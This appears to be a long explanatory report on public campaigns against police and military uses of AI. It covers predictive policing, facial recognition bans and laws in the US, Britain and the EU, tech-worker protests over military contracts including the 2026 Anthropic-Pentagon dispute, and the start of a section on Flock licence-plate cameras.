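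By that October the new mayor, LaToya Cantrell, was developing a similar tool, as The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract* (2018) revealed. Palantir's software had helped analysts list about 3,900 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The new list would name about 2,000 people, and officials intended to offer them social services rather than threaten them with arrest. The criminologist behind the new tool suggested meetings with residents, but one member of the mayor's task force objected that these would be "VERY time intensive and painful".

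In December 2020 the New Orleans city council banned predictive policing by six votes to one. A local group, Eye on Surveillance, had helped draft a much stronger ordinance, but the council removed most of its oversight rules. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, it was unclear whether the ban covered Cantrell's programme or forecasting software the city had from Motorola. Police1 reported that in 2022 a councilman proposed allowing predictive policing again, but withdrew the measure and replaced it with a narrower one.

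### Whether the forecasts worked

Police departments might have dropped these tools without any protest if the forecasts were inaccurate. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. The police there had bought the software but hardly used it, so patrols were unlikely to have distorted the test by preventing the forecast crimes. The journalists counted a forecast as correct if someone later reported a crime of the right type in the right place during the right shift.

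| Crimes forecast | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% |
| All types | 23,631 | Less than 0.5% |

These rates make the software look worse than it was. It produced 80 forecasts a day in a town with about one relevant crime a day, so even if every crime had matched one forecast, only about 1.4% of forecasts would have been correct. A fairer measure is the share of crimes it predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also gave up the software, had written in a thesis that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

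Evidence from a trial in Los Angeles was more favourable. PredPol's algorithm was almost twice as good as police analysts at predicting where crime would occur, and patrols using its forecasts reduced expected crime by 7.4%. The software's developers co-wrote the study. Saunders and colleagues also cite a trial of a different place-based system that found no reduction in property crime.

Poor results alone don't explain when departments stopped using predictive tools. Chicago kept its list for three years after an unfavourable evaluation, and Los Angeles used PredPol for more than eight years without being able to measure its effect. But weak evidence that the tools worked made them easier to give up than a weapon that generals valued. Protest mattered most where it forced a department to produce evidence, as in Los Angeles, and least where a chief had already lost interest, as in Santa Cruz.

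PredPol, by then called Geolitica, announced it would close at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. Such substitution is common in disputes over AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes and found that success was often partial or reversible, and that the availability of alternatives partly shaped the outcome. The study selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so its findings may not apply to quieter disputes.

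### Europe and Britain

European campaigners sought a law covering every police force in the European Union. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have regulated crime prediction as a high-risk use but not banned it. In March 2022 Fair Trials, European Digital Rights and dozens of other organisations called for a ban and found allies in the European Parliament. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to prohibit forecasts based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. National governments wanted to leave their police more freedom, and the final law was much narrower.

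Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may be able to avoid the ban by adding other evidence. The ban also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the Act excludes national security. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of places, so it would have left PredPol largely untouched. It still counts as a restriction, and campaigners can reasonably claim credit for it because it was not in the Commission's draft, but they won it mostly by lobbying and joint statements rather than public protest.

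The Act does not apply in Britain, where opponents relied more on regulators and courts. After the 2011 riots, London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database that scored suspected gang members. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of the people on it were black. That November the data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law and ordered changes. The human rights group Liberty then supported a legal challenge. In 2022 the police conceded that they had operated the matrix unlawfully and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people they considered low-risk. They abandoned the matrix in February 2024 but replaced it with another system for ranking people, the Violence Harm Assessment.

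In *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, Amnesty found that 32 British police forces had used systems that forecast where crime would occur and 11 had used systems that assessed individuals. It called for a ban on both. The government instead announced plans in August 2025 for a map that would use AI to forecast where crime was likely in England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. A white paper on police reform in January 2026 then promised a national centre for AI in policing.

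## Police facial recognition, 2016 to 2026

Police departments found facial recognition harder to give up than crime forecasts. The forecasts were seldom much better than an experienced officer's guess, so departments could drop them without losing much. Facial recognition could identify a stranger from a photograph, and it became much more accurate while campaigners were trying to stop it.

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with lists made from other photographs. If two lists are similar enough, the software reports a possible match. If the police require a closer similarity, the software produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people they want to find.

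Police use the software in two main ways. In a retrospective search, a detective compares a stored image, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photographs. The software returns possible matches, which officers should check against other evidence before arresting anyone. In live scanning, street cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist, and nearby officers stop people the system flags. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that live scanning treats everyone as a suspect, because it takes a biometric print of each person who walks past (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*).

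When a system scans a large crowd for a few people, even a small error rate can make most of its alerts wrong. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, which makes about 50 false alerts. Nearly three quarters of all alerts are then wrong, so campaigners could describe the system as mostly wrong while police describe it as 99.9% accurate. If the system wrongly flags only one in 10,000, there are about five false alerts, and they make up less than a quarter of the total.

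### The error studies

In 2016 Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* estimated that half of American adults were in a facial recognition database that police could search. But the studies campaigners cited most often were about errors. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well three companies' products guessed the sex of 1,270 African and European members of parliament from photographs. The products were wrong about up to 35% of the darker-skinned women but less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. The study did not test whether the products could identify people, but a 2024 lawsuit used the 35% figure as evidence that the technology misidentifies them, according to ID Tech Wire's *Advocacy group sues San Francisco over allegedly illegal use of facial recognition*.

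Also in 2018, the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work. The strongest evidence came in December 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested how well 189 algorithms identified people. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

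Accuracy was already improving. In NIST's tests, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned live in the year to September 2025, though eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. But police forces do not always use the best software. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, disclosed tests of the program that British forces used for retrospective searches. At one setting, it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% of searches for Black people. A replacement without bias will be available from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

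### How American cities banned it

From 2016 the ACLU and its allies promoted a model surveillance oversight ordinance, and 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of it by 2021 (Pandey and Saxena, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, 2026). San Francisco passed its version in 2019. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) describes how it was designed to work. A department that wants a surveillance technology first writes a report on its likely effects. A city technology committee uses the report to draft a policy on how the department may use the technology and its data. Both documents must be public for at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, considers them. The board can approve the policy only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil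 rights.

The department must then report regularly on how it uses the technology (San Diego's ordinance also requires a yearly review), and the city controller audits compliance. In an emergency that threatens life, police can use the technology without a vote, but they must stop within seven days and report to the board within 60. People harmed by a violation can sue if the city does not correct it within 30 days of a written complaint. The San Francisco Administrative Code applies the same rules to gifts, so a company could not lawfully supply free software in secret, as Palantir did in New Orleans.

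The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) made it unlawful for city departments to use facial recognition, with no route to approval. It declared that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". The law stemmed from a 2009 incident in which a licence-plate reader mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), and began to reconsider its surveillance policy.

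A coalition of 25 groups wrote to San Francisco officials in April 2019. Its members, listed in the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, ranged from local socialists and advocates for homeless people to the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power. A board committee approved the ordinance unanimously, and the full board passed it eight to one on 14 May. According to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019), the one opponent, Catherine Stefani, still had concerns about public safety. The Los Angeles Times noted that local opposition was minimal. The police said that they had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, so by their account the ban did not take away a tool they were using.

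Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California passed their own bans within ten weeks. Boston followed in June 2020 and Portland, Oregon, in September. Portland also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. By the end of 2021 about two dozen cities, counties and states had bans or strict limits. Campaigners could move quickly from one city to the next because they had a tested legal text and often the support of the same national organisations.

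### The company moratoria of June 2020

Three large technology companies restricted their sales within three weeks of the killing of George Floyd.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop selling general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it won a £54.7 million Home Office contract for a biometrics system that included facial recognition |
| Amazon | To bar police from using Rekognition's facial recognition for a year | It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 and said in 2024, after news of an FBI project using Rekognition, that it was still keeping to it |
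| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it | Congress has passed no such law, and in 2024 Microsoft wrote a similar ban into the terms of its AI service |

Amazon provides the clearest evidence that the protests mattered. Civil rights groups had been pressing it to stop selling facial recognition to police since 2018, but in 2019 a shareholder proposal to halt sales to governments won only about 2% of the vote. The company changed its position 16 days after Floyd's death. Microsoft and IBM gave up less, since Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police and IBM was a minor supplier.

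Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions still appear to be in force, but the moratoria covered only three sellers. Police had plenty of other suppliers and used them instead. Clearview AI, which has built a database from billions of photographs on the internet, said in 2023 that American police had used it for nearly a million searches.

### How the bans held

Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without its approval in 2021. A year later, it allowed police to use the technology for listed purposes if the software scored at least 98% in a federal accuracy test. New Orleans had banned facial recognition in December 2020, but murders rose sharply, and in July 2022 the city council let police use it to investigate violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private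 camera network, which the 2022 rules did not permit.

San Francisco's general ban still stands, but police found a way round it. According to EFF, they circulated a suspect's picture in 2020, and a regional intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search and sent them the result. The law lets police use such results only if they didn't ask for them, so a department could claim that another agency had volunteered the information. In 2024 the police admitted to evading the ban six times and mostly blamed two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

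That July the non-profit Secure Justice sued the city, alleging that police had broken the ban many times in four years (KALW, *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*, 2024). The group's director, Brian Hofer, who had helped draft the ordinance, said police had ignored every formal request to correct violations.

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, a measure from Mayor London Breed that widened police powers. It lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors, and continue using it after that unless the board votes to reject the policy. Previously, police needed the board's approval before they could start. Proposition E also exempted public safety cameras and drones used in vehicle pursuits from these rules. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office, police can apply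 facial recognition to those drones' video.

The local news site 48 Hills still called the ordinance a success in *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), because it lets the public see who is watching them. But the controller's audit that month found that, six years after the law passed, 31 technologies the city already had in 2019 still lacked an approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The committee responsible had assigned one full-time employee to the work. In one of its yearly reports on its drones, the Fire Department wrote only that it had used them "according to policy".

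With so little supervision inside government, enforcement depends heavily on lawsuits, so EFF considers residents' right to sue essential. A bill that Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced in September 2025 would make suing more expensive. It was still pending in July 2026, when the board also considered replacing yearly audits with one every five years, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*.

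### Detroit and the federal agents

Opposition in Detroit began later, after the police had bought a system. In 2017 the police department signed a contract with DataWorks Plus to add facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Pandey and Saxena write that the department did so without public input or council approval. After months of heated meetings in 2019, the city's police board banned live scanning and limited searches of stored images to serious crimes.

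In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him with a shoplifter. The case became public in June, while crowds across the country were protesting against George Floyd's killing. It supported the campaign against the technology much more directly than Denise Green's arrest in San Francisco had, yet that September the city council voted six to three to extend the software contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that Detroit was using the technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate, who voted for the extension, answered that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

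Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's objection to racial surveillance as one preference among several. That describes the debate fairly, but Tate was also speaking for constituents in a city with one of the highest violent crime rates in the country. Detroit police had already used the system in investigations, so the city's council, unlike San Francisco's, had to consider what the police would lose without it.

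Years of organising did win an oversight ordinance in 2021. It requires a hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, and the police decide what counts as an emergency. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope". Oakland's law is stronger, because the council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before it votes. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff and struggled to get documents from the police.

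The lawsuit brought by Williams and his lawyers did more than the ordinance to limit how Detroit uses facial recognition. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people solely because of a facial recognition match, or solely because a witness picked them from a photo line-up based on such a match. This counts as a restriction on the outcome scale.

No city can restrict federal officers in this way. In 2025 immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs people in the street and searches government databases for their faces. According to a government document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan and officials would keep the photographs for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. San Francisco's coalition had warned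 in 2019 that face surveillance would "entangle people with ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, but the city's ordinance covers only its own departments. Democrats in Congress introduced bills to restrict the app but did not have a majority in either chamber.

### Britain

In December 2017 Ed Bridges was Christmas shopping in Cardiff when he passed a van that South Wales Police were using to scan faces. In March 2018 the force scanned faces at a protest he had joined outside an arms fair. Bridges sued with support from the human rights group Liberty, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. The force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to scan, had not properly assessed the effect on privacy, and had not done enough to check the software for bias.

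The court accepted that the intrusion on Bridges had been proportionate, so police could resume live scanning once they had better rules. South Wales Police rewrote their policies and were scanning crowds again by 2022. The case therefore delayed scanning and changed the rules for it, but it may also have made later scanning harder to challenge, because police could now say they were following the court's requirements. British police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

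The government has since paid £11 million for more live scanning vans, which the Home Office says will triple the number available to forces in England and Wales. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The police also reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison this does not show that the cameras reduced it.

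On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the Home Office announced plans for a specific law on police facial recognition. Police would have to use independently tested software and base live scanning on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office said the consultation had found strong support for the technology as well as demand for safeguards.

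William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) noted that the plan did not explain how police would judge whether a scan was necessary, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. Parliament also has to pass the promised Police Reform Bill first.

Police are adopting new facial recognition tools without waiting for the law. By 20 November, police in London had 100 officers trying out handheld devices that identify a person on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy group, says that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales but 7% of the population. It called for a halt to new deployments until Parliament legislated. Earlier court challenges and campaigning probably help explain why the government is offering a law,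 but the demand for a halt so far counts as no change on the outcome scale.

### The European Union

European campaigners came closer to a national-level ban. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition founded in 2020, collected signatures for a ban on biometric mass surveillance but fell far short of the million needed to oblige the European Commission to respond. It had more success with the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for the AI Act to prohibit live facial recognition in public places. National governments insisted on exceptions for the police, as they had in the Act's rules on crime prediction.

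Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from live scanning in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass its own law allowing such scanning, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours. Retrospective searches are legal under looser conditions.

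These limits are stricter than anything in force in Britain, but they depend on national governments to enforce them. In March 2025 Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act. Tens of thousands of people still marched that June.

### Why cities moved first

Bans have been easier to win locally than nationally partly because the United States has thousands of local governments, and campaigners could choose the most sympathetic. If only 1% of 2,000 councils passed a ban, there would be 20 bans, enough to look like a national movement. A national ban needs a majority in a legislature that also represents the other 99%. A bill to stop federal agencies using facial recognition and to press local police to do the same has failed repeatedly in Congress since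 2020.

The cities that banned facial recognition early also had little to give up and few organised opponents. National governments run police and border agencies that want the technology, and in Britain the ministry that would write a ban is paying for facial recognition vans. Timing also mattered, because San Francisco acted before its police depended on the technology, whereas British ministers can now cite thousands of arrests made with it.

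By relying on evidence of racial bias, campaigners may have made their gains less durable. That evidence was persuasive in 2019, but governments could respond with better software, as Virginia did with its accuracy test and the Home Office with its new algorithm. Pi and colleagues advise people who contest AI systems to argue from procedural rights rather than treat the dispute as purely technical. Some opponents did so from the beginning. On the day of San Francisco's vote, EFF warned that police could soon track people in real time even if the errors disappeared. Improving the software's accuracy does not resolve that objection, and it makes the technology more attractive to the police.

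## Employee protest against military AI contracts, 2018 to 2026

After Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police in 2020, the police used other suppliers. Armed forces have less choice when they want the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies can build it. These companies earn most of their money from civilian customers, and many of their engineers never expected to work on weapons. A company can turn down a military contract without anyone else's approval, and its staff can pressure the executives who make that decision. They can refuse tasks, talk to reporters or resign, and skilled AI engineers are expensive to replace.

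### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would pick out objects such as vehicles and people for analysts to check. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. It said its work was for non-offensive uses, but critics on its staff replied that the same analysis could help choose targets for drone strikes. Managers had expected trouble, and in an internal email that September, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, told colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when announcing the contract.

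The contract became public in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The total later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military work. On 1 June the head of the cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

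A week later Pichai published Google's AI principles. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited the principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

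Protest is the best explanation for the Maven decision, since the software had not failed and Google had hoped for more such work. Giving up the contract also cost Google little. Reports put its initial value at between $9 million and $15 million.

The Pentagon lost little, since Amazon and Microsoft took over the work on drone footage, as Nolan recounts in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Palantir later became the main contractor, and in February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. By then Google had returned to military work as one of four companies sharing a large cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google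 DeepMind, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

On the outcome scale, staff won the cancellation of Google's part in Maven and a restriction on Google that lasted less than seven years, but Maven itself counts as no change.

### Army headsets and Israeli cloud contracts

In February 2019, more than 100 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which projects images over the wearer's view, for American soldiers. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets worth up to nearly $22 billion. Design faults that gave soldiers headaches and nausea then hurt the programme far more than the protest had, and in 2025 the defence company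 Anduril took it over.

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms prevented the companies from shutting off services because of a boycott, so Israel had tried in advance to stop them from withdrawing under pressure.

Opposition among staff grew during the war in Gaza. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that when AI helps to select targets, responsibility is divided among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians, and none of them may fully accept it. This argument helps to explain why engineers felt responsible. Google said that its Nimbus contract was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied Google offices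 in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people over the following week, including some who, according to the organisers, had not taken part.

Protesters at Microsoft achieved more the following year. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Current and former employees had been protesting for more than a year, and that month they set up an encampment at the company's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of them. But on 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

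Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which probably mattered more than the sit-in because it supplied evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's rules. The protests may have made the report harder to ignore. The restriction was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data and planned to use Amazon instead.

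### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute began when Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand, and protest followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude AI models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

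The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a security risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

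Employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later reached nearly 900. Workers at companies including Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

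The letter addressed the problem that had defeated the Maven protest. The Pentagon would go without the technology only if every capable supplier refused. If eight suppliers each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse would be only 43%. A shared letter could improve those odds by making each company more confident that the others would also refuse.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company shared Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to enforce them partly by keeping its models in the cloud and out of weapons. Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Some customers left ChatGPT for Claude, which became the most downloaded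 free app in Apple's American store. Within days, OpenAI added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic. The new wording was the clearest concession that the backlash won, but the deal went ahead.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and civil liberties groups. Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached different results.

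| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
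| Result | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had justified its three measures with a single four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of them. Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator was still writing to Amodei that "we are very close here".

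The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also describes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. The majority's point about new versions is sound, but it applies to every AI supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems but cannot stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

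### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that decisions about lawful military uses of AI belong to the president and Congress, because voters elected them and did not elect Amodei. If one company may forbid a lawful use of its product in war, another with different politics may forbid something that Anthropic's supporters want, such as helping an ally under attack. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, raised a practical worry, the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down during important operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Calling Anthropic in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits would also work poorly in the middle of a battle, but the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said the company had proposed that officials do this.

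Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The democratic argument is a good reason to let a government buy elsewhere, as Lin agreed, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that declines to sell on the government's terms. While other suppliers are willing, a single refusal delays the armed forces and perhaps leaves them with a worse product, but it does not determine what they may do. A refusal by every supplier would, so Hegseth's complaint about a veto applies better to what the employees' letter asked for than to what Anthropic did. A law passed by Congress would avoid this problem, because it would bind every supplier and voters could replace the legislators who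 wrote it.

### Bargaining power since 2018

Google employees protested again in April 2026, when nearly 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Within about a day, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google's chief scientist had signed the brief for Anthropic seven weeks before the agreement.

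The contract says the models should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Legal experts told reporters that these clauses are not binding, according to The Decoder. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. It also gave up any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

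Staff have less power than in 2018, partly because fewer of them now join protests. The 4,000 who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and the 600 who signed in 2026 were about 0.3%. The Maven letter circulated for months, so the comparison exaggerates the decline, but the difference is large. Employees also have more reason to fear for their jobs, because Google dismissed protesters in 2024 and large technology companies have cut many jobs. Amazon announced in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 corporate posts, 4% of its corporate workforce, as part of a restructuring around AI (Fortune (2025)).

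AI that writes code weakens engineers' threat to resign, because a company can replace some of their work with software. The effect is smaller for the researchers who design and train the leading models. Companies were offering them enormous pay packages in 2025, and they may have more bargaining power than anyone who signed the Maven letter. But there are few of them, and many own shares that would lose value if their employer fell behind.

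Refusal has also become more expensive for companies. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Executives who sympathise with their staff now have to weigh the risk of resignations against a possible loss of that size.

Google has kept some internal restraint on military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review (Tom's Hardware, *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). The Maven protest may have helped make such reviews a habit, although nobody has shown that staff pressure decided the outcome of this one.

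Since then, several DeepMind employees have resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former researcher Alex Turner describes how he lobbied Dean, proposed a framework that was not evaluated and finally wrote to the chief executive. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over the military contracts. Resignations like these deprive Google of skilled people, but they also remove some of the contracts' strongest opponents from the company.

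Others are trying to organise. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot on union recognition at DeepMind, which would cover about 1,000 staff. Google says it has acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Recognition would make it harder for managers to ignore the staff, but British law guarantees bargaining rights only over pay, hours and holidays. To gain a say over military contracts, the unions would still have to persuade Google or threaten a costly dispute.

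## The campaign against Flock licence-plate cameras, 2021 to 2026

Opponents of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells licence-plate cameras to local police, could pressure its customers instead of the company itself, whereas Google's staff could pressure only their own employer. Each city, county or sheriff could end its own contract, and far more did so in 2026 than in any earlier year.

### What the cameras record

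A Flock camera sits on a roadside pole and photographs passing vehicles. Its software reads the plate and notes the make, model, colour and details such as bumper stickers and scratches, according to an ACLU description quoted by the news site Common Dreams. The company says the cameras do not identify the people in a car or record continuously. Police can look up where a vehicle has been, or get an alert when a passing car is on a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles.

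Police forces can also search each other's cameras. One Texas department searched more than 103,000 devices during a single homicide investigation, the technology site TechSpot reported. Each force chooses how widely to share its data. New Bedford, a Massachusetts city with 20 cameras, left nationwide sharing in November 2025, but The New Bedford Light reported that about 125 police departments could still see its data.

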